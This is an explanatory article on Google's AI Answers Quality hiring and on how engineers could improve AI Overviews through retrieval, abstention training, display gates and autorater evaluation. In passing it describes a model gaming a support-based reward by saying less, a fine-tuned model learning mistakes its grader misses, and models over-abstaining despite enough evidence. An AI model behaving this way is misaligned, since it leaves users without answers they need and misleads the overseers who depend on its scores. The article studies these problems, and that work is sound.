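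Google was therefore most likely hiring because it was expanding its AI answers and needed more engineers to keep their quality acceptable. Known errors in general probably contributed, since they are one reason to have such a team. There is no direct evidence that particular hallucinations in the news pushed Google to hire, and the dates rule this out for the Guardian's cases.

Google doesn't appear to have said when or why it approved the jobs, though doing so would settle much of this. Search Engine Roundtable, El.kz and Tech Newsday quote the advertisement, but none quotes a spokesperson on the reason for the hiring. Patel's explanation was about the chief of staff and can't be taken to cover AI Answers Quality, especially as it is unclear whether that team is part of Patel's organisation.

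The number of jobs is also unknown. The posting that started the coverage describes a single position, and the junior posting describes another, so the headlines are correct to say "engineers". But a large company can fill several similar jobs from one advertisement, or withdraw it without hiring anyone. Google has not published the size of the team, so even an exact number of hires would not show by what proportion it had grown.

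## How can engineers change what the system retrieves, writes and withholds?

According to the senior posting, an engineer can change the answers people see in three ways: adjusting the signals that select material, training the model that writes the overview, and improving the decision about whether to display it. Which of these helps depends on where the answer went wrong.

Search Engine Land, a trade publication on search marketing, lists several errors from a newspaper's analysis of AI Overviews. For a query about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's site but said there was no record of Ma's induction. Search had found the right site, so an engineer would look first at the excerpt taken from it and at how the model wrote the answer. Another overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year was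 1986. The cited sources conflicted or did not support the claim, so better retrieval or noting the disagreement in the overview might have prevented the error.

In 2024 Google said that AI Overviews usually go wrong because the system misreads a query, misreads a nuance of language on the web, or has too little good information to draw on. Training may help with misreading. When good information is scarce, Google can only search more thoroughly, say less in the overview, or not show one.

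### Finding better material

Search ranks pages by scoring them. Google's real system is far more complex, but suppose it adds two signals, topic match and source quality. For "normal ferritin level in pregnancy", the laboratory's table gets 0.9 and 0.8, a total of 1.7. The maternity guideline gets 0.6 and 0.9, a total of 1.5, so the table ranks first although its range does not apply in pregnancy. An engineer could add a signal for whether a page covers the patient group named in the query. If the table gets 0.1 and the guideline 1.0, the totals become 1.8 and 2.5, and the guideline ranks first.

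The new signal would also help with questions about children's doses or blood pressure in old age. It would not help a pregnant woman who types only "normal ferritin level", because she hasn't said that she is pregnant.

Google's documentation, as Schwartz quotes it, describes the AI features as "integrated directly with Google's core Search ranking and quality systems". A better signal can therefore improve both overviews and ordinary results, but a change meant for ordinary results can also alter overviews that were already good. Schwartz was annoyed that Google announced Gemini 4 Hydrogen in Search a couple of days after it began rolling out its November 2026 core update, a broad change to ranking. If an overview changed that week, a website owner could not easily tell whether different pages or a different model had caused it.

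A good page can still yield a bad snippet. Engineers can split tables so that footnotes stay with their rows, or give the model longer excerpts. Longer excerpts help only up to a point, according to *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google and two American universities. Raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, the word fragments in which LLMs process text, modestly increased the share of test questions answerable from the text. Raising it to 10,000 tokens made practically no further difference.

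Engineers can set when query fan-out runs extra searches, what it searches for and how much of the snippet space the results may take, so that pages on a neighbouring question don't crowd out the guideline. Extra searches don't help if nobody has written a page that answers the question.

Engineers can also change how much the system trusts each kind of source, as Google did in 2024 with satire and forum posts. But sources only partly determine what an overview says. In July 2026 people complained that Google answered "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a black doctor in different styles. Google blamed the websites that the overview drew on, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). Even if those websites differed, Google's engineers could make the system retrieve the same pages for both questions,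 or train the model to treat such pairs alike.

### Noticing that the pages do not answer the question

A page can be relevant to a question without answering it, like the magazine article on iron in pregnancy that gives no figures. Joren and colleagues define a text as sufficient context for a query if and only if the query has a plausible answer given the information in the text. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

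A program can apply the definition to a live query because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The researchers built a test set of 115 pairs of queries and texts, labelled by people and meant to be hard. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 93% of them correctly when given instructions and one worked example, and 87% without the example. Checking whether the known correct answer appeared in the text gave 80.9%, but Google couldn't use that method in Search because it has no answer key for new queries.

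A false page can pass this check, because it detects only whether the text contains an answer, not whether that answer is right. The republished Onion article was sufficient context for "How many rocks should I eat?" because it offered a plausible-looking number. The laboratory's range would probably also pass if the snippet had lost its footnote.

Joren and colleagues also used a smaller, cheaper model that could read only a little text at once, so they split the material into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole as sufficient if any chunk was. This method could miss contradictions between chunks. For example, the laboratory's range and the guideline's threshold might conflict, but the chunk containing each could still be judged sufficient on its own.

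When the retrieved documents don't support an answer well enough, the system can search again before it withholds one. *CLADE* (2026) describes an earlier method that scores the retrieved documents and starts new searches when support is weak. The study itself focuses on evidence that narrows down an answer without settling it. It tests when a model stops abstaining and guesses, comparing evidence that names the answer, evidence that names only the family the answer belongs to, and evidence that names neither.

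This middle case is common in medicine. Suppose the only page Google finds says that the usual ferritin range does not apply in pregnancy, but gives no other figure. An overview could repeat that without inventing a threshold. The woman would learn less than she wanted, but she would know not to compare her result with the usual range.

### Training the model to write differently

Fine-tuning changes how the model writes across many queries. In the simplest version, engineers collect queries, each with its snippets and a good overview, and train the model to write more like these examples. In another version, the model writes several overviews for the same query, people or an autorater grade them, and training makes overviews like the higher-graded ones more likely. The senior posting mentions fine-tuning but doesn't specify the examples or ratings Google uses.

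A grader can reward supported claims by splitting an overview into statements and checking each one against the snippets. A statement fails if it contains a threshold the model misread or a range the model put together from two pages. Training this way on many subjects should reduce misreading, which better retrieval cannot do.

The reward needs careful design because a model can raise its score by saying less. An overview with three supported statements scores 100%, while one with nine supported statements and one unsupported scores 90%, even if the longer one contains the warning a patient needs. Hebditch objected mainly that the liver overview left things out, and checking only the statements that are present does not detect omissions. The grader must therefore also check whether the answer is complete. If the guideline is out of date, the model still gets a full score for repeating it.

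Google could use much the same method to teach the model to state conditions such as age and sex. The training examples would include blood test questions without patient details. The preferred answers would list ranges for different groups, or state that the range depends on age and sex and that the laboratory's own report should give the right one. With enough examples from different tests, the model might learn to do this for tests outside the training examples.

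This can conflict with the reward for support. Suppose the snippet is missing the footnote about pregnancy, but the model learned during its original training that ferritin levels change in pregnancy. A strict grader would mark the warning as unsupported and teach the model to leave it out. Engineers could allow warnings that the snippets don't contain, or make the system search for a page that supports them. Allowing them is quicker, but readers will soon skip the warnings if the model warns about everything.

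Fine-tuning can also make good answers worse. Google would probably have to repeat some of the work whenever it puts a new model into Search, as it did in November. Fine-tuning is also a poor way to correct a single fact, such as a museum's opening date, since retrieval can supply that fact without training.

### Teaching the model to decline

Sometimes the best response is to abstain, meaning to say that the available material does not answer the question. It seems natural that a model with pages to read would be better at this. Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less once they had retrieved text:

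| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Much of this fall is welcome, because the text often contained the answer. But all the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where they should have declined because the text was insufficient. The researchers suggest that having any text at all may make a model more confident. They tested models from 2024, so these rates don't describe Gemini 4 in Search, but work published in 2026 still treats the problem as unsolved.

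The easiest remedy is to tell the model in its prompt to abstain when the evidence is inadequate. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this on small models. It paired each question with four different sets of five passages. The sets were supportive, degraded but still answerable, missing the answer, or misleading, and the models were supposed to abstain on the last two. To make the misleading set, the researchers took a passage with the correct answer and replaced that answer with a plausible wrong one.

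Degrading the passages did little harm. Under the basic instruction, 54.9% of the models' answers exactly matched the expected one, compared with 56.9% when the passages were fully supportive. *CLADE* summarises this line of work as showing that an instruction to abstain works when passages are missing but fails when they are misleading. Misleading passages are a severe test because they look normal, and a model can object only if it already has the correct information. However, search often retrieves such passages. The fictional website of the oil storage company was misleading in this way, and an instruction to be careful would probably not have exposed it.

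Training can change a model's behavior more than a prompt can, but early attempts gave mixed results. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the original answers. The models gave more correct answers in many cases, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. One model, Mistral 3, could be made to abstain more, but it then gave fewer correct answers.

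*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the examples models usually learn from. If every training example rewards an answer, the model doesn't learn what to do when the evidence doesn't support one. The study therefore trained models on matched versions of each question: one with supporting text, one with conflicting text and one with no support. For the ferritin query, the model would see the same question with the guideline, with a contradictory page, and with pages that don't answer it.

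Across four datasets and three model families, the trained models abstained when retrieval had missed the answer. When the text did support an answer, their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of models trained only to answer. This suggests that a model can learn to decline without losing good answers. But the study leaves open how to teach a model to judge whether partly relevant text is enough. Many health queries raise this problem, because the retrieved page may describe the right test but for a different kind of patient.

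A model can also become too cautious. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that write from retrieved text, counts how often a model declines to answer although it has enough evidence. Models differed clearly in how often they did this, and the paper warns that a higher abstention rate does not necessarily make a model more useful. When the evidence was insufficient, many models wrote something plausible that it did not contain instead of declining.

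A model may also detect that a question lacks necessary information and answer it anyway. For example, it might recognize that the normal range for a liver test depends on age and sex but still give a single range. Training it to detect more missing information would not help with that. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures separately how often a model detects that a question lacks a necessary condition and how often it abstains.

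The study counts a response as abstention if it asks for clarification or points out missing context. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same test, and does not accept an answer that lacks sufficient caveats. By this standard, an overview would count as abstention if it told the reader that no single range fits everyone and to use the one on her laboratory report, even though Google would still have displayed it. For the question about liver tests, that may be the most useful answer available.

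### Withholding the whole overview

Google can also show no overview and leave the user with the ordinary results. To judge this option, engineers need to measure coverage, the share of queries that get an overview, and accuracy, the share of displayed overviews that are correct. Withholding overviews lowers coverage, and it raises accuracy only if the withheld overviews are wrong more often than the ones still shown.

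In a hypothetical set of 1,000 queries, the system would answer 600 easy ones with 97% accuracy, 300 harder ones with 90%, and 100 very hard ones with 60%. If Google shows every answer, the groups contribute 18, 30 and 40 errors, or 88 in total. The very hard queries are a tenth of the set but cause almost half of the errors.

| What Google withholds | Coverage | Correct answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Accuracy |
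|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 912 | 88 | 91.2% |
| The 100 very hard queries | 90% | 852 | 48 | 94.7% |
| The very hard and harder queries | 60% | 582 | 18 | 97.0% |
| 100 queries at random | 90% | About 821 | About 79 | 91.2% |

Withholding the very hard group removes 40 wrong answers and 60 correct ones, so Google loses 1.5 correct answers for each error it prevents. Withholding the next group removes 30 wrong answers and 270 correct ones, or nine correct answers for each error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the subject. If a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, Google should withhold both groups. If it does only five times as much harm, Google should withhold only the very hard group. Google could easily justify withholding both groups for questions about a cancer patient's diet, but not for questions about a museum date.

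Accuracy alone can also make withholding look better than it is. Suppose engineers raise accuracy on the very hard queries from 60% to 80%, and Google shows every answer. The system now gives 932 correct answers and 68 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 93.2%. That is lower than the 94.7% from withholding the group, but 80 more people get a correct answer. A team that targets only accuracy might withhold, even where better answers would serve users more.

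The system has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, because real queries don't arrive sorted into three groups. The benefit depends on how good those estimates are. If they carry no information, as in the table's random row, Google loses a tenth of its coverage and accuracy doesn't change. If the system withholds answers to 50 very hard queries and, by mistake, 50 easy ones, it prevents about 21 errors and accuracy reaches only 92.6%.

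One way to get estimates is to ask the model itself. For models they could run cheaply, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and then asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. They asked commercial models for the two most likely answers and a probability for each, which was less expensive. Google would have even more reason to limit computation, because it handles billions of searches a day and has to respond quickly.

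The researchers used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to combine this self-rated confidence with the verdict on whether the retrieved text was sufficient. This produced a score for the risk of a wrong answer, and the system abstained when the score was too high. Withholding every answer with insufficient text would have discarded many correct ones, because models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model could supply the answer, or the one fact missing from the text, from its training.

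When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered around 70% of one set of questions, using the combined score to choose which answers to display made them over 5% more accurate than using self-rated confidence alone. For Gemma, a smaller Google model, the gain on the same set was over 10% at the strictest settings. On a harder set, where Gemma's overall accuracy was only 18.4%, adding the verdict on the text brought no improvement. The method works best for a system that is already fairly accurate but does not reliably identify its weaker answers.

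A gate that withholds answers has a practical advantage over fine-tuning because it is separate from the model that writes them. Engineers can set it strictly for medicine and loosely for creative tasks, as Joren and colleagues suggest, without changing the answers that pass. Google also has long experience of withholding results, and once announced that it had made featured snippets appear 40% less often in certain cases.

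A gate can't stop an error that looks safe. In the invented example, 18 wrong answers remain in the easy group even under the strictest rule, and they may be the most harmful ones. For example, the system might well have assigned high confidence to the advice on pancreatic cancer if it had retrieved pages on pancreatitis. To prevent that error, Google would have to retrieve pages on the right disease or train the model to distinguish the two diseases.

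### Blocked phrases and checks before display

In January, Google stopped showing overviews for two questions about liver tests, but abbreviated versions of the questions still produced overviews. This was likely to happen because people can word the same question in many ways. If they have four names for the test, five ways of asking what is normal and three ways of describing the patient, they can ask the question in 60 ways, so blocking two leaves 58, not counting spelling mistakes.

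Blocking a single phrase also depends on what someone happened to see. Summaries change between searches, as Southern points out. An engineer who repeats a reported query may therefore get a harmless answer and leave the phrase unblocked, even though the next patient gets the bad one.

A better block would match queries by meaning. Engineers could train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect any request for a normal medical range that gives no patient details. This would catch "lft reference range" and wordings that nobody has reported yet. It might also withhold a good overview of normal body temperature, so Google would have to measure how many good overviews the classifier blocks as well as how many bad ones.

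Google already uses classifiers to enforce its content policies. Google's *Our responsible approach to building guardrails for generative AI* explains that its products won't respond if Google identifies a prompt or output that breaks the rules. This applies to Google's generative AI in general. The rules concern harmful, inappropriate, misleading or illegal content, so a normal range for a liver test, copied correctly from a hospital's website, would probably pass these checks.

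The November 2026 documentation deals with accuracy more directly. Google says the page explains "how it checks that responses and links are accurate", and it covers the checks made before Google shows a response. Responses and links need separate checks because a correct statement can link to the wrong page. An overview like the one on liver tests could pass both checks and still leave out what the patient most needs to know. The page also tells website owners what to do when Google misattributes their content, which may help Google find some bad links after users have seen them.

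## How can Google tell whether its answers are improving?

A change that corrects the overview for one question can spoil the overview for another. To find out which happens more often, Google has to grade many answers before and after the change. The senior posting includes measuring duties for this purpose, such as building autoraters and running live experiments. In the copy printed by Search Engine Roundtable, Google also wants the engineer to "ensure launches continue to remain effective", because a change that helped in March may no longer help in June, when both the web and the model are different.

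An autorater can grade thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few, but someone must first check its grades against human judgment.

### The human raters

Google has long paid people outside the company to judge its results. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of these contract raters at about 16,000. Following a manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), they rate how well a result meets the searcher's needs, on a scale from "Fully Meets" to "Fails to Meet". No single rating changes a page's ranking. Google uses the ratings to measure how well Search is working, and as examples of helpful and unhelpful results. In a submission to the UK's competition authority, Google (2026) said raters use the manual as the standard for testing changes.

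The raters also judge AI Overviews. Search consultant Marie Haynes found three overviews among the examples that Google added to the manual in September 2025. Google rated one as "slightly meets" the user's needs and the other two as failing to meet them. Google called the update minor and said its overall guidance had not changed, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. The new examples are therefore weak evidence that Google had become more worried about overviews shortly before it advertised the jobs.

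Google asks raters to represent the people in their region and to draw on their experience as ordinary web users. These raters can tell whether an overview is clear and answers the question, but they may well miss the error in the overview's advice on pancreatic cancer. For medical answers, Google needs specialists like the clinicians who reviewed the Guardian's examples.

Google also uses feedback from users to evaluate its AI features. To protect privacy, it disconnects the data its reviewers see from users' accounts and removes identifying details. A reviewer grading an answer about liver tests therefore probably doesn't know whether a teenager or a pensioner asked, and has to judge whether the answer would be safe for both.

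According to Schwartz, Google's November 2026 documentation on AI answers covers "ongoing evaluation" and "continuous improvements" separately from the checks before display. Google published it with a new collection of pages on ranking, whose principles refer to "rigorous testing". Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles*, adds that website owners can now report problems with a particular update. Google's engineers use these reports to look for faults that affect many sites, and do not treat them as appeals. The reports can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for but, like the Guardian's cases, they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

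### How an autorater grades an answer

Suppose the overview for the ferritin query reads: "A normal ferritin level for women, including in pregnancy, is 15 to 200 micrograms per litre. In pregnancy, a level below 30 indicates iron deficiency, which can cause tiredness." An autorater splits this into single claims and compares each one with the invented pages:

| Claim | What the pages contain | Verdict |
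|---|---|---|
| The normal range for women is 15 to 200 | The laboratory's table gives this range | Supported |
| The range applies in pregnancy | The table's footnote rules this out | Contradicted |
| In pregnancy, a level below 30 indicates iron deficiency | The maternity guideline gives this threshold | Supported |
| Iron deficiency can cause tiredness | The magazine article discusses this | Supported |

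The overview scores three out of four, or 75%. An overview that was wrong only about tiredness would get the same score, but it would be much less likely to mislead a pregnant woman about her result. To account for this, engineers can give some claims more weight, or fail the whole answer if a claim that affects someone's health is wrong.

The verdict also depends on which text the autorater gets. If it gets only the snippet that the writing model received, and that snippet lacks the footnote, it can't detect the contradiction. The test then measures whether the model's answer is faithful to the snippet. If the autorater gets the full page, the test also covers the program that cut the snippet. An engineer who runs both tests can tell whether the model or the program caused the error.

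Xu and colleagues built a grader of the second kind for real overviews, using Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from a different company. It divided 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and sorted them into five categories:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The cited pages directly support the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | They support it in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
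| Ambiguous | They conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | They contradict the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | They do not address it | 7.0% |

The last three categories make up the 11.0% of claims that the researchers class as unsupported.

They then checked both steps by hand. In 100 overviews, the program had extracted 1,379 claims, of which only 24 were badly formed, but it had missed 273 facts, which therefore went ungraded. Two people also reviewed 100 of the grader's verdicts, 20 from each category. After they settled their disagreements, 98 of the grader's verdicts matched theirs. The other two, one marked "clear" and one marked "vague", were too generous.

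The two errors in 100 verdicts could matter because they amount to one in 20 for each of the two categories that contain most of the claims. If 5% of all the claims marked as supported were really unsupported, the total would rise from 11.0% to about 15%. A "clear" claim that should have been marked "vague" would not add to the total. Twenty verdicts per category are too few to estimate these error rates well.

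The share of claims that are unsupported also doesn't determine how many overviews contain one. Suppose 100 overviews make ten claims each, and 100 of those claims are unsupported. The rate is 10% whether the unsupported claims fill ten overviews or appear once in every overview, but 90 overviews are fully supported in the first case and none are in the second. The overviews that Xu and colleagues graded averaged 13 claims, 1.4 of them unsupported.

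People can also catch omissions by listing the facts a good answer must contain and having the autorater check for each one. *PULSAR* (2026), a study of a system that answers questions from company documents, used this method with 64 facts for a sample of 15 questions. A list for the liver query could include the warning about normal results that Hebditch found missing from Google's overview. The "custom autoraters" in the posting could be tools like this, each checking for a particular fault.

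### How well do model graders agree with people?

The percentage of agreement between graders can mislead when most answers are right. If 9% of answers are wrong, an autorater that approves everything agrees with a perfect human rater 91% of the time but finds no errors. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance, as in this example.

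Some studies find that models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) had a small OpenAI model and two graduate students judge 200 factual claims. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had a model and human raters judge whether AI responses broke a given rule. The model agreed with the human raters 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

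Other results are much worse. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions from retrieved university policies, and had GPT-5.4 and human raters grade the answers from 0 to 2. Their average grades for whether the retrieved text supported an answer were nearly the same, 1.667 from GPT-5.4 and 1.632 from the raters, but the kappa was only 0.400. They often disagreed about which answers were weak, and the differences cancelled out in the averages. Such a grader might be good enough for tracking an average over time, but an engineer who used it to find weak answers would often look at the wrong ones. The kappa for whether an answer was correct was just 0.144, and GPT-5.4 was more lenient, with an average of 1.442 against the raters' 1.240.

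Agreement also varies with the task. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.575 between a model's scores and the average of three human raters for generated images, but 0.171 for outreach messages and 0.156 for invented acronyms. People also disagree about the last two, which are largely matters of taste. Even so, Google could not assume that an autorater that works for museum dates also works for a nuanced answer about a medical treatment.

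Matching human raters proves little where the raters disagree. When two students differ on 27% of claims, at least one is wrong about each of those claims. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied the grading of software descriptions, argues that combining people's ratings into one label hides their disagreement and often makes models appear to match or surpass people. The study therefore compared models with people separately on items where people agreed and items where they didn't. The same precaution would be sensible for AI Answers Quality, because raters probably differ most on the team's "hard and complicated queries".

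Leniency is the most worrying bias for Google, since an autorater that penalizes errors too lightly makes the product look better than it is. In *PULSAR*, three experts and a model all preferred the same system, but where the experts and the model differed, the experts penalized that system's hallucinations more heavily. The two wrong verdicts in Xu and colleagues' check were also too lenient, though the sample was small. A New York Times analysis of AI Overviews has also led to a dispute over whether one AI can be trusted to grade another.

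A grader's score can also depend on the order in which it reads two texts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a remedy in which the model compares an answer with a reference answer twice, swapping the order the second time, and averages the two scores. An answer that gets full marks in one order and half marks in the other scores 75%. This method doubles the number of comparisons and doesn't correct leniency that is the same in both orders.

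### Correcting the autorater's count

An imperfect autorater can still give a good estimate of the error rate if engineers know how often it makes each kind of mistake. Suppose 9% of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the autorater flags 80% of the wrong answers (its detection rate) and 5% of the right ones (its false alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 72 | 18 | 90 |
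| Right answers | 45.5 | 864.5 | 910 |
| Total | 117.5 | 882.5 | 1,000 |

The autorater flags about 118 answers, and only 61% of them are wrong. Right answers far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. If Google reported the flag rate as its error rate, it would report 11.75% instead of the true 9%.

The flags come partly from wrong answers and partly from right ones:

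flag rate = detection rate × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

Solving this for the error rate gives:

error rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this is (11.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 6.75 / 75, which is 9%. The formula gives the true rate but doesn't identify which flagged answers are wrong. An engineer who investigated every flagged answer would find nothing wrong with about 46.

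Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. Both estimate the two rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also graded.

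The calibration set has to be large because few answers are wrong. In a random sample of 200 answers, about 18 would be wrong. If the autorater caught 14 of those, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 91%. Small mistakes about the false alarm rate matter even more. If engineers believed it was 7% when it was actually 5%, the formula would estimate that 6.5% of answers are wrong instead of 9%.

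Comparing two models is even harder, because the autorater may not be equally good at catching both models' mistakes. Suppose a new model also gets 9% of answers wrong, but writes more convincingly, so the autorater catches only 60% of its errors. The flag rate falls to 9.95%. If engineers keep the old detection rate of 80% in the formula, they get an error rate of 6.6% and wrongly conclude that the answers have improved. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this error when two models share one calibration, and shows that the bias can become severe when the grader's detection rate is not far above its false alarm rate. The remedy is to have people grade a fresh sample from each model.

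Fine-tuning a model on an autorater's grades could create the same problem, since the model may learn to make the mistakes that the autorater misses. Engineers should therefore evaluate the fine-tuned model with a different autorater or with human raters.

### Live experiments

Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* explains that the company usually starts a live experiment with 0.1% of people and compares them with a control group that keeps the old version. Google ran 16,871 such experiments in 2023, along with 719,326 search quality tests and 124,942 side-by-side experiments, in which raters choose the better of two sets of results. The last two figures are almost double those in an older Google post. The tests cover Search as a whole, and Google doesn't state on the newer page how many concerned AI answers.

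Chance differences between the two groups limit what an experiment can detect. Suppose a change really does cut errors from 9% to 8%. Engineers typically want an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power of the test) and accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (its significance level). These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the number of answers needed in each group:

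(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.01² ≈ 12,200

A common correction for the fact that errors come in whole numbers raises this to about 12,400. With only 1,000 answers in each group, chance alone would typically throw off the difference between the groups by about 1.2 percentage points, more than the improvement itself.

Google has enough traffic, since 0.1% of the estimated 14 billion daily searches is 14 million, but grading the answers is hard. At five minutes per answer, one person would need more than 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to grade 24,800 answers. An autorater can grade them quickly, but its mistakes make improvements harder to detect. With the detection and false alarm rates above, a fall in errors from 9% to 8% lowers the flag rate only from 11.75% to 11%, and engineers would need about 28,400 answers in each group to detect it.

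Testing both versions on the same queries before any user sees the new one takes fewer queries, because an easy query is then easy for both. If the new version corrects 3% of answers and introduces errors in 2%, errors again fall by one percentage point, and about 3,900 queries, each answered by both versions, are enough to detect the drop. Google's side-by-side experiments have this advantage, but they record which results raters prefer, and raters may prefer a confident answer to a correct one.

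Running many experiments also produces false successes. If none of the 16,871 live experiments in 2023 had changed anything, about 840 would still have shown an apparent effect on any one measure at a 5% significance level, and about half of those effects would have looked like improvements. A promising result therefore needs a second test. Engineers can also keep a small group of users on the old version for several months after a launch, then compare the groups again to check that the change is still effective.

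### Why clicks and satisfaction can mislead

In live experiments, Google looks at what people click, how many searches they make, whether they abandon a search and how long they take to click a result. This data is easy to collect because users produce it just by searching. These measures work fairly well for links, since someone who returns at once from a page and tries another probably didn't find what they wanted.

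Clicks and repeat searches are poor measures of an answer that people read without clicking. Suppose a pregnant woman with a ferritin level of 20 reads that 15 to 200 is normal, closes the page and does not search again. Her visit looks the same as that of a user who got a correct answer. If she had read that the range doesn't apply in pregnancy, she might have clicked two links and searched again. A team relying on these measures could mistake her extra effort for a failure and reject the better answer.

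Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% but did not improve users' reported satisfaction. The drop in clicks alone doesn't show whether people found what they needed or believed something false.

Most people look something up because they don't know the answer, so Google can't measure accuracy just by asking them. They can judge whether an overview was clear and quick to read, but not whether a medical threshold was right. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that users' ratings of LLMs reflected their expectations of the model more than its performance. Google's name above an answer could raise its ratings in the same way.

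### Rare errors and regressions

An average over all queries can hide a serious decline in a small group of them. Only 74 of the 7,583 overviews that Xu and colleagues collected, or about 1%, answered health queries. Their sample of trending searches was heavy on sport, so the share in ordinary traffic may differ. At that share, a sample of 12,400 answers would include about 120 on health. If a new model doubled the error rate for health from 5% to 10%, there would be about six more wrong answers, and the overall error rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points, which no one would notice. A test of only health queries could detect the same change with about 470 answers from each version.

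The most dangerous errors may be far rarer than that. If one answer in 100,000 could lead to someone's death, nearly nine in ten samples of 12,400 answers would contain none of these. Engineers have to look for such errors with questions that specialists write about subjects where a mistake does the most harm. The results show whether the new version handles these questions better than the old one, but they do not give an error rate for Search, because the questions are deliberately difficult.

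Regression tests check that a change hasn't broken what already works. Engineers run a fixed set of queries with known good answers before every launch. Google made 4,781 launches in Search in 2023, about 13 a day, and any that changed ranking could also have affected overviews. The set should include many wordings of questions the system has answered badly, such as the rock and liver questions. It should also include queries the system answers well, or engineers won't notice when a stricter rule withholds good overviews.

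Google also needs to run each query several times. If a dangerous sentence appears in one in ten answers, a single run has a 10% chance of showing it, and 20 runs have an 88% chance of showing it at least once.

The web also changes between tests, so an answer can get worse even if nobody at Google has changed the model. Engineers can store the snippets from an earlier test and give the same ones to the old and new models. Any difference between the answers then comes from the writing, not the search. But the stored snippets and approved answers go out of date. If a medical body changes its ferritin threshold and nobody updates the test, the system will fail it for giving the correct new figure.

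## What do the postings show about Google's plans for Search?

A job posting can show that a team exists, what work the employer wants done and which skills that work requires, but not a design, a budget, a schedule or whether anyone was hired. An employer advertising for engineers may be planning to build something new or to check what it already has.

The December postings show that AI Answers Quality works on both retrieval and answer generation, since Google listed new signals, retrieval-augmented generation and fine-tuning among the tasks. They don't show whether Google is replacing its methods or tuning the ones it has. The stock sentence about reimagining search, which Tech Newsday took for a plan, is not evidence of either, because Google was still using it in August 2026 to advertise work on sports scores and weather. Google's later postings and the changes it made to Search during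 the year are better evidence.

### Half a year later, in the same team

On 5 June 2026, Google advertised for a Software Engineer III in AI Answers Quality, in Mountain View or Cambridge. The job required two years of programming experience, the same as the junior job Google advertised in December, so these two postings are the fairest pair to compare.

| | Junior job, December 2025 | Software Engineer III, June 2026 |
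|---|---|---|
| Required language | Python | Python or C++ |
| Preferred experience | Kotlin or C++, accessible technologies | Information retrieval, search quality, ranking, machine learning |
| AI products named | AI Overviews and AI Mode | None |
| Answers Google wants | "Factual, helpful, and nuanced" | "Nuanced" |
| Training the LLMs | A duty | Not mentioned |
| Deciding whether to display a summary | A duty | Not mentioned |
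| Measurement and live experiments | A duty | A duty |
| Design reviews and documentation | Not mentioned | Duties |
| Base pay | $141,000 to $202,000 | $147,000 to $211,000 |

The new preference for experience in retrieval and ranking is the most informative change. Google probably wrote it for this job, because its standard text mentions information retrieval only in a long list of fields from which it welcomes ideas. An engineer with that background could improve the material the model receives, for example by getting the maternity guideline to rank above the laboratory's table. The preference would fit a team that was shifting its attention from writing the overviews to finding the sources. But Google did not require the experience, and a single vacancy may just fill a gap in a team that already has people who train models.

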